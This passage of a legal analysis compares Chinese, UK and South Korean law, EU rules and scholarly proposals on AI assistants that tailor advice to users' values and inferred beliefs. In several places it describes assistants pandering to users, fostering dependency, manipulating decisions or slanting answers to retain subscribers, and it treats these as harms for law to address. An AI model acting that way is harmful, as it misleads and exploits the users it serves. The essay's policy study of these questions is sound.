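The broader reading seems better, but the duty may still be weak in practice. Article 17 lets the provider choose between an impersonal option and an off switch, so the maker of a chatbot might offer only the switch. If the chatbot itself is the "recommendation service", the provider must stop providing it once the user switches it off, and a user who refused tailoring would lose the assistant. Article 38 of the DSA prevents this by requiring a version that works without profiling.

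The penalties also vary widely. The 2022 provisions set a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) where no other law specifies a penalty. Breaking Article 42 of the network data regulation can cost a company up to 1 million yuan, according to Sabio's (2024) translation, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*. Serious violations of the Personal Information Protection Law can cost up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

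### Tags, beliefs and consent

China's 2022 provisions require services to let users choose or delete the tags used to target them. A stored label such as "religious conservative" is clearly a tag. A memory note that the user values family duty is probably also a tag if the assistant uses it to tailor answers on other subjects. If a guess about the user's values exists only in the model's activations, the user has nothing to delete.

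Article 10 prohibits companies from tagging users with unlawful or harmful information. An earlier draft would also have banned discriminatory or biased tags, but the final text dropped that ban, as Toner and colleagues note. The provisions therefore do not prohibit labeling a user by religion.

China's Personal Information Protection Law is stricter. Article 28, in China Justice Observer's bilingual version, defines sensitive information as information that could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property if leaked or misused. Its examples include religious belief, health and all data about children under 14. To process sensitive information, a company needs a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and the person's separate consent, meaning consent to that particular use. The company must also assess the impact beforehand and tell the person why the processing is necessary and how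 it affects them.

Article 28 does not name political opinion or sexual orientation, but its examples are not exhaustive, so both could still meet the general test. For example, a leaked guess that a user opposes the government could endanger that user.

For ordinary information, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) differs from EU law mainly because Article 13 does not include a company's legitimate interests as a general legal basis. An assistant's maker must therefore realistically rely on consent or necessity for a contract. Under Article 16, a company may not refuse its service to someone who withholds consent, unless the service needs the information.

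Article 24 also lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that may significantly affect their rights and interests, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. As under Article 22 of the GDPR, ordinary advice about a job will rarely count as such a decision. Article 24 also bans unreasonable differences in prices and other terms of trade, so an assistant may not quote a user a higher price because it infers that the user is anxious about a parent.

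### Values the user cannot change

China's 2023 measures require generative AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party officially lists twelve, including patriotism, harmony, equality, the rule of law and dedication to one's work. The 2022 provisions also require recommendation services to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and to display matching content prominently on front pages and in lists of popular searches.

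These requirements leave an assistant a lot of room on the question about leaving a job to care for a parent. Advice that stresses either family duty or a career is compatible with the official list, so the assistant could follow the user's own priorities. But if a user writes in the settings that they favor independence for Taiwan, the assistant may not adapt its answers to that view, because the measures prohibit content that undermines national unity. The user's declaration of values makes version A the easiest to justify in Europe, but in China it cannot override the values that the state has fixed.

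A user who opts out of personalization still gets a default assistant that must express the same official values. Chinese law therefore gives users some control over whether a company adapts answers to them, but much less over the answers' political limits. Article 38 of the DSA, by contrast, lets the company choose the default's values.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of China's rules on human-like AI with laws from New York and California on artificial intimacy. 辛 argues that China builds values into the design of AI, while American law assumes that AI is a value-neutral tool and leaves users to decide how to use it, except in extreme cases such as suicide. This contrast fits those rules well, but it fits Chinese law as a whole less well, since the opt-out and the right to delete tags also rely on individual choice.

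China's 2023 measures contain one protection that EU equality law lacks. Providers must take effective steps to prevent discrimination by faith, among other grounds, when they design algorithms, choose training data and provide services. An assistant that gives religious users less complete financial advice could therefore breach the measures. Users can complain to the authorities, but the measures give them no right to compensation for such a breach.

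### The rules on human-like AI

Since July 15, 2026, China has had separate rules for AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules, translated in full into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless they involve such interaction. So a work assistant that also offers a lonely user daily companionship could fall under the rules.

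Article 8 comes closer to regulating value adaptation than most laws. It prohibits a service from excessively pandering to users in ways that make them emotionally dependent or addicted and damage their real relationships. It also prohibits psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful rights and interests. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulative AI, this second ban does not require significant harm. Agreeing with a user about family duty would not by itself breach either rule, but encouraging the user to drop friends who disagree might.

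The rules also require a company to observe its users. It must recognize and respond to extreme distress, and notify a guardian or emergency contact if the user's life is at risk. It must also warn users who show signs of dependency and remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Users who opt out of personalized answers should therefore still expect the service to evaluate their mood. The company could still use signs of distress only for safety, and never to choose the values in its advice.

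In China, users can copy and delete their chat history, and a company needs separate consent to train models on sensitive information from chats. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the earlier rules on algorithms and generative AI still apply alongside the new ones. The new rules repeat the ban on content that violates core socialist values and extend it to training data.

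As the rules took effect, some products were withdrawn. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that three major Chinese AI services, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had announced the suspension of their AI agent features. The law may not have been the reason. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao cited "product adjustment", and quotes an industry observer who pointed to limited commercial prospects as well as compliance.

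### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered solely automated decisions with significant effects, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have applied since February 5, 2026.

A company making such a decision can now use most of the ordinary legal bases, including its legitimate interests, which the old Article 22 ruled out. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and a company judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

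A British company could therefore argue that its legitimate interests are enough to justify an assistant hiding full-time jobs from a user it takes to be a parent, provided the company offers these safeguards and complies with equality law.

The rules remain strict if the decision relies even partly on special category data. The company then needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that requires or permits the decision. If the assistant hid jobs in bars because it guessed that the user was Muslim, legitimate interests would not be enough.

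Ordinary advice usually falls outside these articles, as it does in the EU, but the general rules on special category data still apply. According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, an educated guess about someone's religion is not necessarily special category data. It becomes so, however uncertain the guess, if the company intends to make the inference or treats the person differently because of it, as Version D does.

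The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has not issued a specific rule for assistants that adapt their values. In its 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, it treated developing a model and developing an application based on it as separate purposes, so a company needs to justify personalization separately from training. In January 2026, the ICO published a report on agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. It warned that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly, give it more personal information than it needs, and unintentionally cause it to infer special category data. It also warned of the risk of concentrating personal information in a single assistant. These warnings apply well to an assistant that reads someone's email and calendar and then advises them on family matters, but they do not specify how much tailoring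 is acceptable.

The UK has no equivalent of Article 38 of the DSA. The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates illegal content and protects children from harmful content, but does not give adults a general right to a service without profiling. Adults have only the GDPR's right to object to profiling. Children have something closer to a non-profiled option, because under the ICO's statutory children's code, online services they are likely to use should switch profiling off by default unless there is a compelling reason to have it on.

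British equality law goes further than the EU directives. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits service providers from treating people worse because of their religion or philosophical belief, disability or sexual orientation, and protects adults from unjustified age discrimination. It also covers people the provider wrongly believes belong to a protected group. A Christian user who received less complete advice than a secular user could therefore bring a claim in Great Britain. Northern Ireland has its own law, which also covers political opinion.

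### South Korea

Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. They cannot refuse if the company based the decision on their consent, a statute or a contract, so the right is much weaker for users who accepted personalization when they signed up.

The right to an explanation is broader because it does not require a significant effect. For less important decisions, the company can give a simpler explanation based on its published criteria. The right still requires a decision, such as an assistant rejecting a user's application for a service. An assistant that only advises a user to stay with a parent has probably not made a decision on the user's behalf.

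South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, adds few rules on tailoring. Companies must tell users in advance that a service relies on generative AI and label its output. Additional duties, including risk management, human oversight and explanations, apply to "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. These duties could cover an assistant that screens job applicants, but normally not one that discusses a user's career. As a general principle under the act, people affected by AI should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The act does not require companies to offer an option without profiling. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

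Article 23 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act treats "ideology" and "belief" as sensitive data, along with political opinions, health and sex life. A detailed value profile could come closer to ideology or belief than to anything on China's list of sensitive data. In South Korea, a company needs separate consent to process sensitive data unless a law requires or permits it.

The Korean regulator has applied Article 23 to inferences. In November 2024, it fined Meta about 21.6 billion won, partly for processing sensitive data without separate consent. Meta had collected the religion, political views or same-sex marital status of about 980,000 users from their profiles. It had also used the pages people liked and the advertisements they clicked to create advertising categories linked to particular religions and to being gay or transgender. The case concerned advertising, but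 the article applies to any use of the data.

### Versions B and D in the three countries

The three countries' rules lead to these results for the saved note about family duty (version B) and the guess that the user is a religious conservative (version D):

| Country | B: a note in memory | D: a guess about the user's group |
|---|---|---|
| China | Lawful with consent, or if the contract requires it | Unlawful without separate consent |
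| United Kingdom | Lawful, usually even without consent | Unlawful without explicit consent |
| South Korea | Lawful with consent, or if the contract requires it | Unlawful without separate consent |

In China, the user must be able to delete the note in version B. If the 2022 provisions cover chatbot answers, the user must also be able to stop the note from shaping those answers. Consent may not be enough for version D, because the company must also show sufficient necessity, which is difficult if the assistant could ask the user what matters to them.

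A British company can normally base version B on its legitimate interests, as long as the note reveals nothing sensitive and the company respects objections. The new freedom to make automated decisions does not help with version D, because the assistant treats the user differently based on a guess about their religion and politics.

A Korean company could also try to justify version B by its legitimate interests, but these must clearly outweigh the user's rights, so consent is safer. The note would need separate consent if it recorded a religious or political belief, such as a user's statement that their faith requires them to care for their parents. The guess in version D needs separate consent from the start, and the user's general agreement to personalized answers would not count as that consent.

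## Which effects does no current rule address?

A company can obey every rule in Europe and still give two users very different pictures of the same issue. Suppose both users have declared their values, consented to tailoring and read clear notices. The assistant says nothing false, sells nothing and treats no protected group worse. When they ask about a referendum on inheritance tax, one reads mostly about keeping family farms together and the other mostly about inequality.

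Apart from China's list of official values and the US conditions for government purchases, hardly any law specifies which values an assistant may adapt to, or requires it to give users with different values the same facts. The law also does little about effects on public debate rather than on individual users, or about effects that build up over years with the user's consent.

### Could existing law keep the facts the same?

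When explaining an estate tax, an assistant can discuss family farms first without changing its figure for how many estates would pay. A rule of factual constancy would let the assistant vary this emphasis by user but require it to give everyone the same figure. Such a rule matters because personalization can cause factual errors, as Sun and colleagues found.

The GDPR's accuracy principle covers only personal data. A company may breach it by wrongly recording that a user is Catholic, but not by misstating the number of taxable estates, which is not information about the user. Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) argues that the principle seems to apply only to the data a company feeds into its analysis, not to the conclusions it draws. The EDPB's concern about inaccurate inferences suggests a broader reading, but even that would not cover a wrong tax figure.

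Consumer law comes a little closer to addressing these effects. Its ban on misleading practices covers only commercial decisions, but Directive 2019/770 also requires digital services, generally including those provided in exchange for personal data, to perform as consumers can reasonably expect. A user could argue that nobody expects an assistant to change tax figures to suit the user's politics. The company would reply that all assistants make mistakes and that it warns users about them. The user would also first have to discover that the figures had been changed, and could then demand only a fix, a lower price or an end to the contract.

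Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell have proposed that developers be legally required to make their models more truthful. According to the University of Oxford (2024), developers would have to be open about their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build fact checking and confidence scores into the output. Wachter argues that current incentives favor limiting liability and maximizing profit over truthfulness. Such a duty would help with false figures, but it would do less about two accurate answers that each leave out half the debate, unless it also required completeness, which is much harder to define.

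Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system does not steer replies to purely factual questions, but it classifies each question as a whole. If someone asks whether to support a tax and how many families would pay it, the system steers the entire reply, including the part that gives the number. A legal rule would have to apply to individual statements. It could forbid an assistant from asserting something to one user that it denies to another, and an auditor could test for that. Requiring the same selection of facts for everyone would go too far, because a farmer and a tenant need to know different things about the tax.

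### Effects on groups and on public debate

Privacy law gives rights to individuals, protects their personal interests, and has courts weigh those interests against society's. Van der Sloot's *The Individual in the Big Data Era* argues that this focus on the individual is becoming obsolete because large-scale data analysis concerns groups and affects society in general. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) observes that such analysis looks for types of people, and that the individual is often incidental to it. Helm's *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data* points out that people may not know they belong to a group an algorithm has created, so they can hardly organize to object.

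Suppose there are ten main arguments about the inheritance tax, and an assistant gives arguments 1 to 6 to users with conservative values and arguments 5 to 10 to users with progressive ones. Everyone gets six accurate arguments, but the two groups have only two in common. No individual has an obvious complaint. Yet when the two groups discuss a vote on the tax, each may find the other's reasons baffling, and neither can look up what the other was told, as newspaper readers can by buying another paper. A service designated under the DSA has to assess its effects on civic discourse, but it does not have to show its users what others read.

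One response is to give rights to groups. In *Big Data and Large Numbers of People*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes group privacy as a right that belongs to a group as a whole, like a nation's right to self-determination. He argues for this right because digital technologies mostly target people as members of groups. On this view, religious conservatives could object to a company's model of what they like to hear, even if each user had consented to its use.

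In *Two Concepts of Group Privacy*, Loi and Christen (2019) distinguish between a group's interest in keeping its members' shared secrets from outsiders and its interest in stopping others from drawing inferences about it. They doubt that any right should protect the second interest, and find a right held by the group itself especially implausible.

There are some practical reasons to doubt that a group right to block inferences would work for AI assistants. An assistant may tailor its answers to people who mention church suppers, but nobody represents that group, and its boundaries may shift with the next model update. Some members may like the tailored answers that others want to stop. The right could also obstruct research that reveals discrimination against the groups it is meant to protect.

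A group right would not suit the tax example, because poorer public debate affects everyone, including people the assistant never sorted into a group. Van der Sloot mentions that scholars have also proposed treating privacy as an interest of society. This approach would fit better, because a regulator could act without finding a victim or a spokesperson.

It is uncertain how serious the harm is. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists polarization among the risks of personalized models, largely by analogy with social media. But the evidence from social media is mixed. In an experiment on Facebook during the 2020 US election, Nyhan and colleagues cut people's exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in their political attitudes. An assistant might have a stronger effect because it writes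 the argument itself and answers objections. The experiment also altered feeds for only three months, so it is weak evidence about the effects of talking to an assistant for years.

### Can people consent to hearing less?

Explicit consent can make most adaptation lawful, with a few exceptions such as the AI Act's bans and the advertising rules. But users consent to a use of their data, and neither they nor the company can know how years of tailored answers will affect the users' opinions.

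*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) describes how the range of what a person hears could narrow. Users can react only to the answers they see. If the system learns from those reactions, its next answers resemble the ones they liked, and over time the users behave more like their past selves. In a hypothetical example, an assistant starts by drawing half its arguments from each side of politics and moves two percentage points a month toward the side the user prefers. After a year, 74% of the arguments come from that side, and after two years 98% do. No single month's change would look like manipulation, and the user could have agreed to all of it.

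Human rights law protects freedom of thought in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 10 of the EU Charter. States may sometimes restrict how people express their beliefs, but may never restrict what people think. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, described four parts of this freedom: people should not be forced to reveal their thoughts, they should not be punished for them, their thoughts should not be impermissibly altered, and states should maintain conditions in which people can think freely.

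Version D of the answer about family duty touches the first part, because the assistant guesses a faith the user has not revealed. Gradual narrowing concerns whether thoughts are altered and whether people have the conditions to think freely. It is hard to decide when influence becomes impermissible, since good arguments also change people's minds. Shaheed suggested considering whether the person consented, whether the influence was hidden, and whether one side had much more power. Tailoring that a user openly asked for does much better on these criteria than a hidden guess, which does badly, even if the tailoring narrows what the user hears.

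The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem in *Larissis v. Greece* (1998). It accepted that Greece could punish air force officers for pressing their faith on subordinates, but not for doing the same to civilians, who could more easily walk away. Dependence can therefore turn ordinary persuasion into improper pressure. Most users can close an app, so the comparison is strongest for children and people who rely heavily on an assistant.

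Treaties that protect freedom of thought bind states, not companies, and courts have rarely decided cases on that right alone. So a user is unlikely to win a case against an AI company on this basis today. The right could still influence legislation and the risk assessments under Article 34 of the DSA. That article does not name freedom of thought, but its list of fundamental rights is not exhaustive.

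### Making companies justify their guesses

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a "right to reasonable inferences". They argue that people have some control over the data a company collects, but very little over how the company evaluates them. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights to know about, correct, delete and object to them are weaker in practice.

The right would apply to high-risk inferences. An inference could qualify in either of two ways: by invading privacy or damaging someone's reputation, or by being hard to verify while serving as a basis for an important decision. Before making such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain:

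- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. Users' expectations would not settle the matter, because a practice can become common without being justified.

In version D, the company would have to explain why a church supper is acceptable evidence of someone's faith, why faith is relevant to advice about a job, and how often the guess is right. It would struggle to show relevance if asking the user works better. The reliability of many guesses about values would also be open to question. *Personalisation within bounds* cites a system that took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker valued benevolence, and took making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing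 power and conformity. However, such a guess might fall outside the proposed right if it was not especially private and affected only ordinary advice.

Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that lawmakers would have to balance their proposed right to reasonable inferences against trade secrets, intellectual property, free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. Since 2019, the Court of Justice has narrowed the gap by extending Article 9 to wrong inferences and strengthening the right to an explanation. But companies still have no general duty to publish a justification before they draw inferences about users. Such a duty would not prevent narrowing based on values the user declared, because the company would have inferred nothing.

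### Who should set the limits?

Kirk and colleagues start from the problem that a few developers and raters currently decide which values a model expresses. They want to let users choose, within limits that different bodies set:

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | Legislators | No user may have the model incite genocide |
| Company limits | Developers and providers | One company allows far-left and far-right views, while another allows only centrist ones |
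| The user's choice | The user | Style, reading level and values, within the other limits |

The framework lets companies set limits within the law and users make choices within those limits. It makes clear who is responsible for each choice, but it leaves the most disputed questions to companies, which may answer them according to their "profit motives", as Kirk and colleagues recognize. Companies that build on another developer's model also inherit its limits, so a few developers could set the range of permitted values for many products.

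*Personalisation within bounds*, an earlier version of the framework, also distinguishes things a model must not do from things it must do. One possible requirement is to present several viewpoints on contentious topics, such as whether to legalize cannabis. If legislators made this compulsory, users could still choose the emphasis but would keep hearing other views. Someone would have to decide which topics are contentious and which viewpoints to include, and a government might use that power to promote its own views.

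### Audits, competition and loyalty

In *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) address the wider problem of model output that systematically favors certain social, cultural or political perspectives. Output can be biased in this way without containing any false statement. They argue that the AI Act and the DSA reduce this bias mostly as a by-product of rules with other aims.

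They recommend audits that compare a model's answers with the positions of political parties and test how the answers change when users state their opinions. Outside auditors and vetted researchers would get access, and authorities could order changes to a product's design, including in response to complaints. Auditors could also count how many arguments the tailored answers to different groups of users share, which was two out of ten in the tax example. The count would depend on who wrote the list of arguments, and a higher count would not always be better, since complete overlap would leave no room for tailoring.

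Kuenzler and Schmid trust competition more than content rules, which they fear would turn companies into editors and give officials a way to pressure those companies. They would bring language models under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of large platforms, and give users a say in how developers design and train models. They accept that a more open market may attract bad-faith actors.

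Competition could weaken the influence of one company's slant, but it does less to counter an assistant that slants its answers differently for each user. Companies might even compete by agreeing with their users more.

A duty of loyalty would address that incentive. The American law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue for a broader duty of loyalty in privacy law, and Kuenzler and Schmid also want regulation to make companies act in consumers' best interests. Under such a duty, a company could not have its assistant stress family obligations because guilt keeps the user subscribed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect answers that match a person's values to be more persuasive to that person, and they see no way to remove this risk from the method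 itself. The motives of whoever controls the assistant therefore matter a great deal.

Critics of Balkin's idea, notably Lina Khan and David Pozen, object that a company cannot be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting their data. It is also unclear what loyalty would require when someone enjoys hearing only one side. Kirk and colleagues caution that a model can satisfy a user's preferences without serving interests the user would endorse on reflection. Overriding those preferences for the user's own good would be paternalistic, but always following them might narrow what the user hears.

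### The case for leaving the gaps open

People have always chosen newspapers, friends and clergy who share their values, and no law requires a priest to add the secular view. Adults who want advice based on their own priorities can reasonably ask why an assistant should be different. This argument strongly supports version A but only weakly supports version D, because a user may not know that the assistant has guessed their politics, whereas newspaper readers know which paper they bought.

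A ban on value adaptation would also give everyone the same default values, which would suit people with unusual priorities least. Kirk and colleagues say developers have typically shaped such defaults with feedback from fewer than 100 people. They cite a model that was asked what a wedding looks like and described mainly Western and American ones.

The free-expression argument is strongest against rules on which values an assistant may stress. Kuenzler and Schmid note that authorities have used public safety and health to justify restrictions on speech. A regulator that could decide how much weight an answer about tax should give to fairness or family would be taking a side in the referendum.

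That objection is much weaker against a rule requiring factual constancy. If an assistant had to tell every user the same number of taxable estates, the state would not have to decide which number is right. A company could still comply by giving every user the same wrong number.
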